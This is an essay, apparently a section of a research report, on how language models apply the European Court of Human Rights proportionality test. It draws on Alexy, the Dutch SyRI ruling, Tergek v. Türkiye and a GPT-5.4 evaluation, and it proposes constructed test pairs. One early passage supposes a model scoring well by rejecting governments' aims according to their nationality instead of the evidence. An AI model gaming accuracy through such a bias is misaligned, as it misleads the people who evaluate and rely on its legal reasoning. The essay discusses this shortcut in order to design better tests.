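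Sometimes the judges supply the aim. In *Surikov v. Ukraine*, the government did not comment on its aims, and the Court identified four. But in more than forty other judgments, the Court found a violation because the government failed to state an aim, and Orcan could not find a clear rule for when the judges will supply one. It is therefore hard to mark a model's answer as right or wrong when the government has stated no aim.

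The check has become stricter. Orcan counted 125 violations, including those of Article 18, which forbids states to restrict rights for hidden purposes, and 81 of them came in the last ten years of his study. The judges also examined the facts more closely. Hungary ended the term of András Baka, the president of its Supreme Court, after he had criticised the government's reforms, and said that this served the authority and impartiality of the judiciary. The Grand Chamber, the Court's largest formation, noted that the proposal to end his term came soon after his criticism. It put the burden on the government to show another reason, which the government could not do.

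The Court's overview of its 2017 case law explains, in *Other Convention provisions*, that a restriction can satisfy the relevant clause because it genuinely pursues a listed aim, and still violate Article 18 if another, improper purpose was predominant.

The easiest strategy for a model is to accept whatever aim the government states. In 1,000 violation judgments with Orcan's proportions, about seven would depend on the aim. A model that accepts every aim would get at most about seven verdicts wrong for this reason, and fewer if it went on to find those measures disproportionate. Its outcome accuracy would be almost the same as that of a model that checks every aim carefully.

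A model could also learn a shortcut from past cases. After 2010, aim violations made up about ten times as large a share of all violations found against Eastern European states as of those found against Northern and Western ones. A model that is more likely to reject a government's aim because the government is Russian might match more judgments than one that accepts every aim, without examining the evidence.

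### Constructed pairs that would expose the errors

Pairs of nearly identical cases can distinguish these errors from correct reasoning. The facts below are invented, and the cases in each pair differ only as stated.

| Error | First version | Second version | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating any statute as sufficient | A statute allows interception of foreign calls, and published rules contain all six safeguards | The same rules are in a confidential manual | First: legality passes, so continue. Second: violation |
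| Weighing an unlawful measure | A by-law bans leaflets "near the station" and leaves the distance to each officer; nobody has been hurt there | Two people died in a crush there last year | Violation in both |
| Accepting an aim from the wrong list | A state expels a preacher for his newspaper articles, citing only national security; he complains under Article 10 | It expels him for his religious services, citing only national security; he complains under Article 9 | First: aim passes, so continue. Second: violation |
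| Assuming that all privacy aims apply to expression | Customs officers read a trader's letters, citing only the country's economic well-being; he complains under Article 8 | They stop him publishing the letters, citing the same aim; he complains under Article 10 | First: aim passes, so continue. Second: violation |
| Accepting a pretext | A reform removes a senior judge; the government published the plan two years before she criticised it | The government first proposed the reform nine days after her criticism and cannot explain the timing | First: aim passes, so continue. Second: violation |

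The correct answer is the same in both versions of the second pair. If a model finds a violation when nobody has been hurt but no violation after the crush, it has weighed the benefits of a measure that had already failed an earlier stage of the test. In the other pairs, the correct finding on legality or aim changes, so a marker has to read that finding as well as the verdict. A model might decide that the preacher's expulsion was disproportionate in both versions, and so reach the right verdict in the second version without noticing that Article 9 does not list national security as a legitimate aim.

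The facts must also include a statement that the government relies on no other aim. Otherwise a model could reasonably answer that the expulsion protects public safety, and a real court might agree.

### Tests of models on these two steps

Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 directly on both steps. The model discussed the aim in practically every answer, whichever prompt it received, but omitted lawfulness more often than any other step. Discussing the aim is weak evidence that the model can check it, because an answer gets credit for step occurrence if it merely mentions "the reputation or rights of others". At the rate Orcan found, a sample of 22 cases would probably contain none in which the judges rejected the aim, so accepting every aim would have done little to lower a model's score.

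The quality ratings do not settle the question either. With two of the three prompts, the LLM judges rated the discussion of the aim lower than the discussion of the other steps, while the law students found the most serious weaknesses in the discussion of necessity.

In Habernal and colleagues' labelling experiments, legality was also harder for models to recognise than aim. The gap was widest for Legal-BERT, a small model trained on legal texts, which scored 86 on passages about legitimate purpose and 37 on passages about legal basis. This is probably because aims appear in stock phrases from the Convention, while discussions of legality mix national statutes with the facts of the case.

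A better test of the aim step would use judgments in which the aim failed. Orcan's annex lists all 111. Because they date from 2020 or earlier, current models may have memorised some, so a researcher should also change the decisive fact in each, as in the constructed pairs.

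## Suitability, necessity and balancing as three separate questions

Once a judge has accepted the legal basis and the aim, three questions remain, and each requires a different comparison. To assess suitability, the judge compares the measure with having no measure. To assess necessity, the judge compares it with milder measures. The judge compares the measure's benefit with its harm to the right only at the balancing stage.

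A fact that decides one question can therefore be irrelevant to another. The importance of the aim matters in balancing but not in assessing suitability or necessity. For example, a measure that does nothing to prevent terrorism is unsuitable, however important it is to prevent terrorism.

### Falconers and puffed-rice rabbits

A judge needs to consider little when a measure fails early in the proportionality test. Alexy's *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality* gives the example of a German Federal Constitutional Court decision on a law that required people who wanted only a falconry licence to pass a shooting examination. The judges could not see how this would help anybody practise falconry properly, so the law failed on suitability, however easy the examination was. Such cases are rare because, as Alexy points out, nearly every measure helps its aim at least a little.

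In the other case, the government had banned sweets made of puffed rice, especially Easter rabbits and Santa Clauses, because shoppers might mistake them for chocolate. The ban helped, but a duty to label the sweets would have protected shoppers just as effectively and let the manufacturers carry on selling them. The ban therefore failed on necessity, and the judges did not have to decide how important consumer protection is.

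Alexy describes suitability and necessity as rules against avoidable sacrifices. If the falconry examination is abolished, falconers gain and nobody loses. If a label replaces the ban on puffed-rice rabbits, manufacturers gain and shoppers are as well protected as before. Economists call such a change a Pareto improvement. Balancing begins when no such change is available, so that protecting the right further would mean sacrificing something else.

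### The leaflet ban in numbers

The ban on leafleting within 100 metres of the station can fail at any of the three stages, depending on the facts. Suppose that with no rule, the crowd blocks the exits for 100 minutes a week and the tenants' group reaches 2,000 commuters each morning. The group reaches 200 under the ban and 1,800 under the milder rule, the ten-metre strip. These figures stay the same in all four versions below, which differ only in how long the exits are blocked under each rule.

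| Version | Minutes blocked under the ban | Minutes blocked under the strip | Result for the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | Fails suitability |
| B | 10 | 10 | Passes suitability, fails necessity |
| C | 10 | 12 | Passes suitability and necessity, very likely fails balancing |
| D | 10 | 70 | Passes suitability and necessity; balancing could go either way |

In version A, the crowd is queuing for a coffee kiosk, so banning leaflets achieves nothing. In version B, the strip keeps the exits as clear as the ban does and lets the group reach 1,600 more people, so the council should have chosen the strip.

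In version C the strip works slightly less well than the ban, so the ban passes the necessity test. The judge must then decide whether two minutes a week justify cutting the group off from 1,600 commuters every morning, and few judges would think so. In version D the ban saves an hour compared with the strip. A judge who worries about people being crushed in a blocked exit could reasonably uphold the ban.

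The judge can reach different results in C and D only by still considering the strip at the balancing stage, because in both versions the ban saves 90 minutes and the group loses 1,800 readers compared with having no rule.

In *Beit Sourik Village Council v. Government of Israel* (2004), a case about the route of the separation barrier in the West Bank, the Supreme Court of Israel considered the same alternative route under both necessity and balancing. The alternative would have done less harm to Palestinian villagers, but the military commander said it would also provide less security. The judges accepted his view, so the chosen route passed necessity. They then held that its extra security did not justify the extra harm to the villagers, so parts of the route failed balancing.

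Whether version C is a necessity case is also arguable. Alexy requires the two measures to be equally suitable only "broadly speaking", so a judge could treat two minutes in a hundred as no real difference and find that the ban fails on necessity. Anyone who uses version C to test a model should accept either route, provided the model explains how it treats the two minutes.

Version B assumes that the strip places no burden on anyone else. If the council had to pay stewards €90,000 a year to police it, the strip would be milder for the tenants but worse for taxpayers. Alexy's necessity rule presupposes that the choice between the two measures does not affect any other principle or goal, so on his account the stewards' wages would have to be weighed at the balancing stage.

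### Alexy's weight formula

Alexy tries to give the balancing stage a definite structure. He begins with what he calls the Law of Balancing: the more a measure harms one principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the other. By a principle he means a norm that calls for as much of something as the facts and competing norms allow, such as freedom of expression. His weight formula puts this into symbols:

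W₁,₂ = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) / (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

The number 1 stands for the right that the state restricts, and 2 for the competing right or interest.

- I₁ is the intensity of the interference with the right. I₂ is how badly the competing principle would suffer if the state did not interfere.
- W₁ and W₂ are the abstract weights, meaning how important each principle is before anyone looks at the facts of the case.
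- R₁ and R₂ are the reliability of the factual assumptions, meaning how sure we can be that the measure harms the right and that it helps the competing principle.
- W₁,₂ is the concrete weight of the right relative to the competing principle in this case.

The right prevails if the result is above 1, which makes the restriction disproportionate, and the competing principle prevails if it is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a stalemate, in which the state may choose whether to impose the restriction, so a court has to let it stand.

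Alexy grades the intensity of an interference as light, moderate or serious, and gives these grades the values 1, 2 and 4. He doubles the value at each step because he thinks a right should resist more and more strongly as the interference with it becomes more intense.

His worked example concerns the satirical magazine *Titanic*, which had called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A court in Düsseldorf ordered the magazine to pay the officer DM 12,000, about €6,000. The magazine complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that the order violated its freedom of expression.

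The constitutional judges regarded the award as a serious interference, mainly because it might make the staff less willing to go on working as they had. They thought the harm done by "born murderer" was moderate at most, since the magazine had given several people joke birth names in the same recognisably humorous style. "Cripple" was different. They considered it humiliating to describe a severely disabled man that way in public, and they called the harm serious. Alexy compares only the two intensities, so the other four values cancel out:

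| Words | I₁, harm to expression | I₂, harm to the officer | W₁,₂ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Born murderer", if the harm is moderate | 4 | 2 | 2 | Damages disproportionate |
| "Born murderer", if the harm is light | 4 | 1 | 4 | Damages disproportionate |
| "Cripple" | 4 | 4 | 1 | Stalemate, so damages may stand |

This matches what the judges decided. The magazine won on the first insult and lost on the second.

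But the numbers had very little effect on the result. When the abstract weights and the reliabilities are equal, a scale of 1, 2 and 3 would give the same winners as 1, 2 and 4, and so would any other rising scale. The formula adds only that a serious harm outweighs a moderate one, which nobody doubted. The dispute was over whether €6,000 in damages is a serious interference with a widely read magazine's freedom of expression. If the judges had called it moderate, the first row would have come to 2 divided by 2, which is a stalemate, and the officer could have kept his damages for both insults.

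Alexy accepts that each number in his formula stands for a proposition, such as "The interference with the freedom of expression is serious", that someone has to justify with arguments. A reader can use the formula to check whether a conclusion follows from the grades a judge has given, but not whether those grades are right.

The choice of scale matters once the other values differ. Elsewhere Alexy gives a factual assumption a reliability of 1 if it is certain and ½ if it is merely plausible. If a restriction is certain to interfere moderately with a right, and the serious harm it prevents is merely plausible, the result on Alexy's scale is 2 / (4 × ½) = 1, so the restriction stands. If serious counted as 3 instead of 4, the result in the same case would be 2 / (3 × ½), or about 1.33, and the restriction would fail. A concrete weight of 1.33 in a language model's answer therefore depends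 on the choice of scale as well as on the assessment of the facts, and the answer should include reasons for both.

Lawyers also disagree about how disproportionate a restriction must be before a court should strike it down. Ralf Poscher, one of Alexy's critics, has suggested that courts could forbid only gross disproportion, or guarantee a minimum of each right. Alexy replies that a rule against gross disproportion still involves balancing but gives the state some discretion, while a guaranteed minimum that judges set without balancing is a different test. In version D of the leaflet case, a judge who found the ban somewhat excessive would strike it down under the ordinary standard but uphold it under the gross disproportion standard.

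### When merging necessity and balancing is an error

Here are three invented sentences about the leaflet ban. In each one, the writer answers one question with material that belongs to the other.

> A blocked exit can cost lives, so a ten-metre strip would not be enough.

> No milder rule would keep the exits as clear, so the ban is proportionate.

> The ban cuts the group off from 1,800 commuters a morning, so it goes further than necessary.

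The first sentence is wrong in any legal system. The danger of a blocked exit shows why the aim matters, but the writer has not compared the strip with the ban. In version B the strip would be enough, no matter how many lives were at stake.

The second sentence is wrong under German law, because a measure that passes necessity can still fail on balancing, as the ban does in version C. It is also wrong under Canadian law, where the last part of the *Oakes* test concerns the measure's effects. The European Court of Human Rights would probably find it insufficient too, because the court looks for a fair balance even when the state has no milder option.

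Whether the third sentence is correct depends on the court. A German or Canadian lawyer would object that it names no alternative to the ban, so it cannot establish that the ban fails the necessity test. At the European Court of Human Rights, "necessary in a democratic society" also covers balancing, so the sentence is an acceptable but thin conclusion.

Merging necessity and balancing under one heading is an error in some legal systems and normal in another. Leaving out either one is more serious. A marker should check that the answer, anywhere in its text, compares the measure with any realistic alternative and compares its benefit with its harm. For a German or Canadian case, the marker should also check that each comparison is under the right heading.

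Whether the ban fails on necessity or on balancing matters in practice, even though either failure is a violation. If it fails on necessity, the council can adopt the strip and keep the exits just as clear, but if it fails on balancing, the council has to accept a bit more crowding. The evidence that could save the ban differs too. The council can answer a finding on necessity with new measurements showing that the strip works badly. In version C it has already done that, and more of the same measurements would not help. A model advising the council would need to identify which of the two tests the ban fails.

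### Welfare-fraud profiling in the Netherlands

The best privacy example of merged questions comes from The Hague District Court (2020), which applied Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The court had to decide whether the Dutch state could use a system called Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI) to look for welfare and tax fraud.

*Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) uses the legislative history to reconstruct the system's two phases. Public bodies such as municipalities, welfare agencies and the tax authority handed over data about residents. A foundation called the Information Bureau replaced names with codes, combined the files and compared them with a secret risk model. It then restored the identities of people whose data looked suspicious and sent their files to the ministry, which examined them using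 a method that was also secret. The government gave a few examples of warning signs, including owning several garages and having owned several vehicles.

The legislation allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to imagine any personal data that fell outside them. If the ministry submitted a risk report on someone, the report could stay in a register for two years without their knowledge. Several civil society organisations sued.

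Nobody disputed that the system interfered with private life or that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim. The judges left the question of legality open, because they thought the law's safeguards were inadequate in any event. They took up the remaining questions in an order that does not match the four-stage test:

| Question in the four-stage test | What the judges decided | Where they dealt with it |
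|---|---|---|
| Suitability | SyRI was "not an unsuitable instrument" | Under "pressing social need" |
| Necessity | The claimants had not shown that stricter checks on applications would do the job | Under "pressing social need" |
| Balancing | The law did not strike a fair balance | Under "proportionality and subsidiarity" |

The claimants had argued that SyRI projects "have not borne fruit". The judges answered that the state did not have to prove beforehand that the system worked, which is a very undemanding test of suitability. They based the need for action on undisputed estimates that included €153 million of social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion of welfare fraud. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* calls the court's acceptance of a pressing social need somewhat disappointing, but consistent with the leeway states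 have under the Convention.

The state lost on the question of fair balance. The government had refused to disclose the risk model even to the judges, so they could not check how it worked. A person named in a risk report could hardly contest it. The authorities had used SyRI only in what they called problem districts, and it risked singling people out because of their income or immigrant background. No independent body reviewed a project as a whole before it began. The court declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect on the successful organisations and the people they represented.

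In one passage, the judges said they could not conclude that the interference was always "proportionate and therefore necessary". This order would be wrong in German law, but it makes sense under Article 8, where "necessary" is the overall conclusion. The word "subsidiarity" can also confuse a reader who knows only the four-stage test. In Dutch law it usually means that the state must choose the least intrusive means, so it corresponds to the necessity stage of that test. However, the judges had already dealt with the claimants' main alternative under a different heading.

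European data protection law gives "necessary" another meaning. The judges interpreted Article 8 using principles from that law, including data minimisation, which limits personal data to what is "necessary" for the purpose of the processing. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius find this use of data protection law a little strange but see no major problem with it. Someone marking an answer about SyRI may therefore find "necessary" used for the whole Article 8 test, the question about milder alternatives, or the amount of data.

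A model might answer that SyRI violated Article 8 because a more transparent system would have caught just as many fraudsters. The verdict is right, but the model has turned a finding about balancing into one about necessity. The government had argued that people would adjust their behaviour if it published the indicators, which implies that a transparent system would work less well, and the judges did not find otherwise. They held that the secrecy was too harmful without safeguards to make up for it. A ministry that relied on the model's answer might think it could win next time by proving that secrecy makes the system more effective.

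The judges also said that using risk profiles for inspections does not in itself violate Article 8, and van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius conclude that little can be inferred from the ruling about automated fraud detection in general. A good test would change the facts so that the law requires an independent body to check the risk model and approve each project, and officials to notify everybody who receives a risk report. The answer on stricter application checks should stay the same, while the balance should shift in the state's favour. Raina and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 only on freedom of expression, so their results do not show how it would handle a privacy case like this one.

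### Do rights and public interests have a common measure?

In version C of the leaflet case, the judge had to compare two minutes of blocked exits with 1,600 lost readers, which have no common unit of measurement. Justice Antonin Scalia of the US Supreme Court complained in 1988 that this sort of balancing is like asking whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy.

The Greek constitutional lawyer Stavros Tsakyrakis made the best-known version of this objection in *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2009). He argues that balancing presupposes a common measure for rights and public interests, that none exists, and that the appearance of measurement hides the moral questions judges are deciding. The European Court's decision in *Otto-Preminger-Institut v. Austria* (1994) illustrates the concern. Austria had seized a satirical film that would have offended Catholics, and the Court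 found no violation, noting that the overwhelming majority of people in the Tyrol were Catholic. If courts weigh offended feelings against a speaker's right, that right gets weaker as more people take offence. Weighing also cannot settle the moral question of whether anyone has a claim to protection from offence.

Matthias Klatt and Moritz Meister replied in *Proportionality—a benefit to human rights?* (2012) that balancing doesn't need a natural unit for both sides, though they accept that there is none. In their view, judges compare the constitutional importance of protecting the right with that of achieving the aim. A rough scale like Alexy's is enough for that, and judges use moral argument to decide which grade each side gets. Alexy also rejects Tsakyrakis's charge that the method pretends to do without morality. In the *Titanic* case, the judges could grade the second insult as serious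 only by making the moral judgement that it was humiliating.

The reply seems right about lopsided cases. Anyone can see that a five-year prison sentence for leafleting is worse than two minutes of crowding, without scoring them. The reply is less convincing when the two sides are close. Constitutions rarely rank a particular harm to speech against a particular gain in safety, so a judge who weighs them from "the standpoint of the constitution" is often relying on their own view. Imparato and colleagues, who are not hostile to the test, warn that without criteria in the constitution such review will be "highly discretionary and variable from case to case".

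If Tsakyrakis is right, there is no true balance for a model to find, and a verdict that matches the court's is only a successful prediction. A marker could still assess whether the model identified the moral question and argued about it well, but should give no credit for a number.

If Klatt and Meister are right, a model's balance can be wrong in a stronger sense, for instance if it treats a light benefit as justifying a serious harm. Some cases would still have more than one accurate answer. Three grades on each side give nine possible pairings, and three of these are stalemates, in which the state may lawfully choose either course. Reasonable people will also disagree about the grades. On this view, a model's balance is accurate if its grades are defensible and its conclusion follows from them.

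Both sides could accept a check that keeps the station, the crowd and the 100-metre zone the same but raises the fine for leafleting from €200 to €20,000. The facts should say that everyone already obeys the ban, because otherwise the higher fine might deter more people and slightly increase the benefit. The harm is then greater and the benefit is the same, so we can tell that the case for the ban is weaker without a common measure for the two. If a model finds the ban disproportionate with the small fine and proportionate with the large one, its balancing is wrong, whichever theory is correct.

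## Whether models carry out every step, and how well

In an experiment on freedom of expression by Raina and colleagues, law students judged that GPT-5.4 rarely left out any of the European Court's four steps. They found its reasoning weakest on the last step, necessity in a democratic society, which contains most of the proportionality test.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers collected 30 recent judgments on Article 10 and gave GPT-5.4 about 5,000 words of facts and national law for each. They asked for an assessment of up to 1,000 words and a prediction of whether the Court had found a violation. They also supplied the application numbers of the precedents the Court had cited, but not the names or texts of those cases. The model answered each case under three different prompts:

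- The plain prompt told it to apply the Court's standards, without listing any steps.
- The expert prompt included a four-step procedure written by a legal expert.
- The guide prompt included a procedure that GPT-5.4 had drawn up itself after reading the Court's official guide to Article 10.

The three law students rated the answers to 22 of the cases, comparing two answers side by side, each from a different prompt. Each student gave 60 sets of ratings, 20 for each prompt. A step scored 0 if it was missing and 1 to 5 otherwise.

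Three LLMs (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) marked the answers by the same criteria. They were told that law students had written the answers.

### Missing steps

The table gives the approximate share of the students' votes that counted each step as present.

| Step | Plain prompt | Expert prompt | Guide prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Lawfulness | 90% | 98% | 100% |
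| Legitimate aim | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Necessity in a democratic society | 95% | 100% | 95% |

The only notable gap is that models sometimes omit the lawfulness step under the plain prompt. It was missing about 10% of the time according to the students and about 18% according to the LLM judges.

The 10% amounts to six votes out of 60. Across all prompts, the three students each judged whether 240 steps were present, and the published figures imply that only 13 of their 720 votes were "absent". The students disagreed about 11 steps, and each disagreement required at least one "absent" vote. If all three had marked the same step absent, only ten such votes would have remained for the 11 disagreements. So whenever one student thought GPT-5.4 had skipped a step, at least one other thought it was there.

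Many of these split votes may be due to models covering a step very briefly. In its plain-prompt answer on *Tergek v Türkiye*, for example, GPT-5.4 covers lawfulness in a single sentence, under a heading it shares with the legitimate aim. Markers could reasonably disagree about whether that counts as carrying out the step.

A model can also consider a step but leave it out of its answer. GPT-5.4 reasons internally before it answers, using on average about 1,700 to 3,600 tokens (words or parts of words) depending on the prompt. OpenAI does not disclose this reasoning. Raina and colleagues marked only the written answer, which seems right for legal work because a client or a judge can check only that.

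The students recorded "necessity in a democratic society" as a single item. An answer got credit for it whether or not it compared the restriction with a milder one or weighed the benefit against the harm. These counts therefore do not show how often GPT-5.4 skips suitability or confuses necessity with balancing.

### The quality of the reasoning

| Measure | Plain prompt | Expert prompt | Guide prompt |
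|---|---|---|---|
| Students' average rating of the steps | 3.95 | 4.45 | 4.22 |
| LLM judges' average rating of the steps | 3.61 | 4.13 | 4.00 |
| Students' rating for conciseness | 3.87 | 4.38 | 4.10 |
| LLM judges' rating for conciseness | 3.83 | 4.49 | 3.92 |
| Outcome accuracy | 82% | 77% | 77% |

Students and LLM judges both ranked the expert prompt first and the plain prompt last. Part of the expert prompt's lead over the plain prompt comes from the zeros given for missing steps. Without them, that lead shrinks from 0.50 to about 0.35 on the students' ratings and from 0.52 to about 0.2 on the judges'. The expert prompt also required four paragraphs with the same headings as the marking scheme, which must have made the steps easier to find and may have made them look more complete.

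The accuracy figures are not very informative, because they barely differ from the score a model would get by always giving the most common answer, and they did not correspond to the quality of the reasoning. The Court found only five of the 22 restrictions lawful, which is too few to show whether GPT-5.4 can recognise a justified restriction.

The weakness in the necessity step appeared under all three prompts. Raina and colleagues also read the answers against the judgments and list five errors that keep coming back:

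- vague conclusions on points where the Court is firm
- too much reliance on what national courts had decided, sometimes in rulings that a higher court later overturned
- shallow proportionality analysis that misses the practical considerations in the Court's balancing
- a tendency to predict a violation
- references to too many paragraphs of the facts

They regard the first three as the most serious. The last is fairly harmless. GPT-5.4 cited about 21 paragraphs of facts per case and the Court about 13, but all the paragraphs the model cited existed. It also found 81% to 86% of the paragraphs that the Court relied on and that were available to the model.

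### Can anyone mark these answers reliably?

The three students agreed about whether a step was present 97% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.14. The corrected figure is low because only 13 of their 720 votes were "absent", so two votes drawn at random would match 96.45% of the time. Two students' votes on the same step matched 96.94% of the time. That is 0.49 percentage points above chance, or 14% of the possible 3.55-point gain.

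The figure is low because there were hardly any clear omissions for the students to agree about, so it is not evidence that they were careless. Likewise, the corrected figure for the quality ratings fell to 0.09 because the ratings were crowded at the top of the scale.

The LLM judges agreed with each other much more on quality, at 0.41. But none of them matched the students' average rating closely:

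| LLM judge | Correlation with the students on quality | Average difference from the students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.33 | −0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.24 | −0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.16 | −0.26 |

Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges are consistent with a pattern that language models share, rather than with human judgement. They may be right, but the students' ratings are too noisy to establish this. If three raters agree at only 0.09, the average of their ratings has a reliability of roughly 3 × 0.09 / (1 + 2 × 0.09), or 0.23. A perfect judge of legal quality would then correlate with that average at about √0.23, or 0.48. A judge as noisy as the three in the study, with a reliability of 0.41, would correlate with it at about √(0.23 × 0.41), or 0.31, even if it assessed exactly the same qualities as the students. The observed correlations run from 0.16 to 0.33. This calculation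 is rough, since the true ceiling depends on how the researchers pooled the ratings, but it suggests that noise could account for much of the gap.

The ratings for individual steps are better evidence of a real difference. The LLM judges mostly marked down the legitimate aim, while the students marked down necessity, and random noise would not obviously produce that pattern. Someone who relied on the LLM judges alone would try to improve the wrong step.

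The model judges also agreed little with each other on conciseness, where their agreement was only 0.08. Claude Opus 4.7 was about half a point stricter than the students, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was nearly half a point more generous. It is also unclear whether people or models mark more harshly. Raina and colleagues reported in a workshop abstract of the study that the human evaluation was stricter overall, but in the full paper the students' ratings for quality are slightly higher than the judges'.

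Experienced examiners disagree too. *GPBam* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026), a study of German law examinations, cites research in which many markers graded the same exam answers on a scale from 0 to 18. The highest and lowest marks for the same answer differed by 6.47 points on average. The study also cites a method that breaks the model answer into separate criteria and checks each one. Its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.78 on a set of legal questions, compared with 0.35 for a single overall score. For proportionality, this would mean asking a marker whether the answer names a milder measure and whether it says how well that measure would work, rather than asking for one mark out of five for "necessity".

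### One case, step by step

The study's appendix reprints GPT-5.4's answers on the European Court of Human Rights case *Tergek v. Türkiye* (2025), so readers can see how the model handled the whole test.

Abdül Samed Tergek was in prison in Kocaeli for membership of an organisation that the Turkish authorities class as terrorist. In October 2018 his sister posted him 31 pages printed from the internet, and in December his wife posted him 61. The prison withheld both sets, which he said contained physiotherapy exercises for an injured ankle and material for a course in real-estate management.

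A judge who supervises prison decisions ruled that withholding the sister's printouts without examining their content was unlawful, and Tergek received them a year late. He never received his wife's printouts. The prison relied on an earlier decision about the general risks of internet printouts and did not discuss the content of hers, and the Turkish courts upheld the refusal.

The Strasbourg judges found no violation, by four votes to three. GPT-5.4 predicted a violation under every prompt.

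| Step | The Court's majority | Plain prompt | Expert prompt | Guide prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interference | Yes, with the wife's printouts | Yes, with both sets | Yes, with both sets | Yes, with both sets |
| Lawfulness | Accepted, since nobody disputed it | Accepted in one sentence | Probably not lawful | Doubtful, but assumed for the sake of argument |
| Legitimate aim | National security, preventing disorder and crime | Preventing disorder or crime, prison security | Preventing disorder or crime, prison security | Prison order and security, preventing communication within a terrorist organisation |
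| Necessity | Yes | No | No | No |

**Interference.** All three answers get this right for the wife's printouts, but they also count the sister's letter. The Court had declared that complaint inadmissible because the Turkish judge had already recognised the violation and put it right. Admissibility was not part of the model's task, so it is hard to fault GPT-5.4 for including the letter. But each answer then uses it as evidence against the state, and the plain-prompt answer gives it its own section.

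Raina and colleagues make the related criticism that the model gave too much weight to the Turkish judge's ruling, which they describe as overturned by the Constitutional Court. The judgment does not quite support that description. The Constitutional Court dismissed Tergek's later complaint, but by then the ruling had taken effect and he had his sister's printouts. The European Court of Human Rights relied on the ruling as an acknowledgement that his rights had been violated. The model's mistake was to treat a decision about the printouts from his sister as if it also counted against the refusal of those from his wife.

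On lawfulness, the majority accepted the undisputed legal basis in two sentences, without deciding which of two sections of the Turkish prison law provided it. With the expert prompt, GPT-5.4 wrote a long paragraph and concluded that the interference was probably unlawful. With the plain prompt, it accepted the legal basis with little discussion. Both answers got low marks on this step. The expert-prompt answer had a vague conclusion, and the plain-prompt answer was too short and mixed lawfulness with the aim of the interference.

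Like the model, the three dissenting judges had serious doubts. They pointed out that neither section mentions photocopies or printouts, or lets a prison withhold a document because of its format. The Turkish Constitutional Court had held that the section on publications did not cover photocopies, but it had not named another legal basis.

The parties' agreement did not fully settle the question of lawfulness either. Ní Chinnéide (2025), in *Procedural and substantive deference*, notes that in *Günana and Others v. Turkey* the Court found a violation on that ground even though the applicants had not contested it.

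But GPT-5.4 gave weaker reasons for its doubts than the dissenting judges did. Under the expert prompt, it complained that the prison had reasoned in general terms, that the authorities had classified the printouts inconsistently, and that nobody had looked at the content. The first and third complaints are mostly about necessity. None of the three answers includes the simple point that the statute does not mention printouts, although the text the model received contained both sections.

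The guide-prompt answer has the best structure because it is argued in the alternative: even if the interference had a basis in law, which is doubtful, the state would still have to show that it was necessary.

**Legitimate aim.** The model identifies the aims correctly, except that it omits national security. Under the expert prompt, however, it spends half of this step on the objection that the authorities never explained why ankle exercises endangered the prison, which is an argument about necessity. Putting the argument here doesn't harm the verdict, but a marker who reads only the aim paragraph would find much of it off topic.

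**Necessity.** Here the model and the majority part ways. The majority treated the refusal as a general measure, a rule that applies to a whole category of cases without looking at each one. It held that the more convincing the general reasons for such a rule are, the less its effect in a particular case matters. The reasons it accepted were practical:

- Checking large numbers of printouts could overwhelm prison staff and burden the courts.
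- Somebody usually reviews books and periodicals before publication, whereas nobody reviews printouts, so messages from outside could slip in among them.
- Prisoners had other ways to get reading matter, such as the library.

It added that the Turkish Constitutional Court had already weighed these interests carefully, so there was no reason to replace its view.

GPT-5.4 produced almost the opposite argument, in favour of assessing the pages individually. With the plain and expert prompts, it also suggested milder measures, such as checking the printouts and removing only the problematic pages. This is a proper but incomplete necessity argument. The obvious objection is that someone would have to do all this checking, and none of the three answers addresses the workload. The students gave the plain-prompt and expert-prompt answers 2 out of 5 each for this step.

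Paragraph 23 of the facts given to GPT-5.4 summarises the Constitutional Court's leading decision on photocopies, including its finding that inspection would place an unreasonable burden on prisons and courts. Raina and colleagues suggest that the European Court drew on tacit knowledge of how a prison has to work, which the model lacks, but the model didn't need that knowledge to find a point stated in its input. The European Court relied on paragraph 23 and three other paragraphs of the facts. All three of the model's answers cite the other three paragraphs but not paragraph 23. They dismiss the Constitutional Court's later decision as a formulaic reference to earlier case law, without considering the earlier case that paragraph 23 summarises.

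An automatic check of the references would credit these answers with finding three of the four relevant paragraphs, but it would not detect that the missing one contained the state's best argument.

The answers also misused precedent. One of the case numbers supplied to the model, 48876/08, belongs to *Animal Defenders International v. the United Kingdom*, in which the Court upheld a ban on political advertising on television and radio. The majority in *Tergek* cites it to explain why a general rule can be more practical than a case-by-case check. All three GPT-5.4 answers instead cite it in support of individual assessment. The model had only the number, so it may have failed to match it to the content of the case. The published measures cover references to the facts but not whether a precedent supports the sentence that cites it, which a practising lawyer would worry about at least as much.

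### Was the model wrong about Tergek?

Its verdict was defensible, since one vote would have changed the outcome. The dissenting judges thought the majority had departed from settled case law, and stressed that the ban covered all prisoners and all content, with no exception for health or education. Ní Chinnéide also finds the dissent convincing. She asks why printed diagrams of physiotherapy exercises should be harder to check than handwritten ones, which the prison would presumably have let through, and suggests a stricter regime only for prisoners who pose a particular risk. Verfassungsblog's *Behind Bars, Beyond Rights* (2025) calls the Court's caution troubling, since prisoners depend entirely on the state.

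GPT-5.4's scepticism about the prison library is partly supported by some tension in the judgment itself. When the government argued that Tergek had suffered no significant disadvantage, the Court replied that his access to the library was irrelevant to the withholding of these particular documents. It later counted the library among the reasons why the ban was proportionate.

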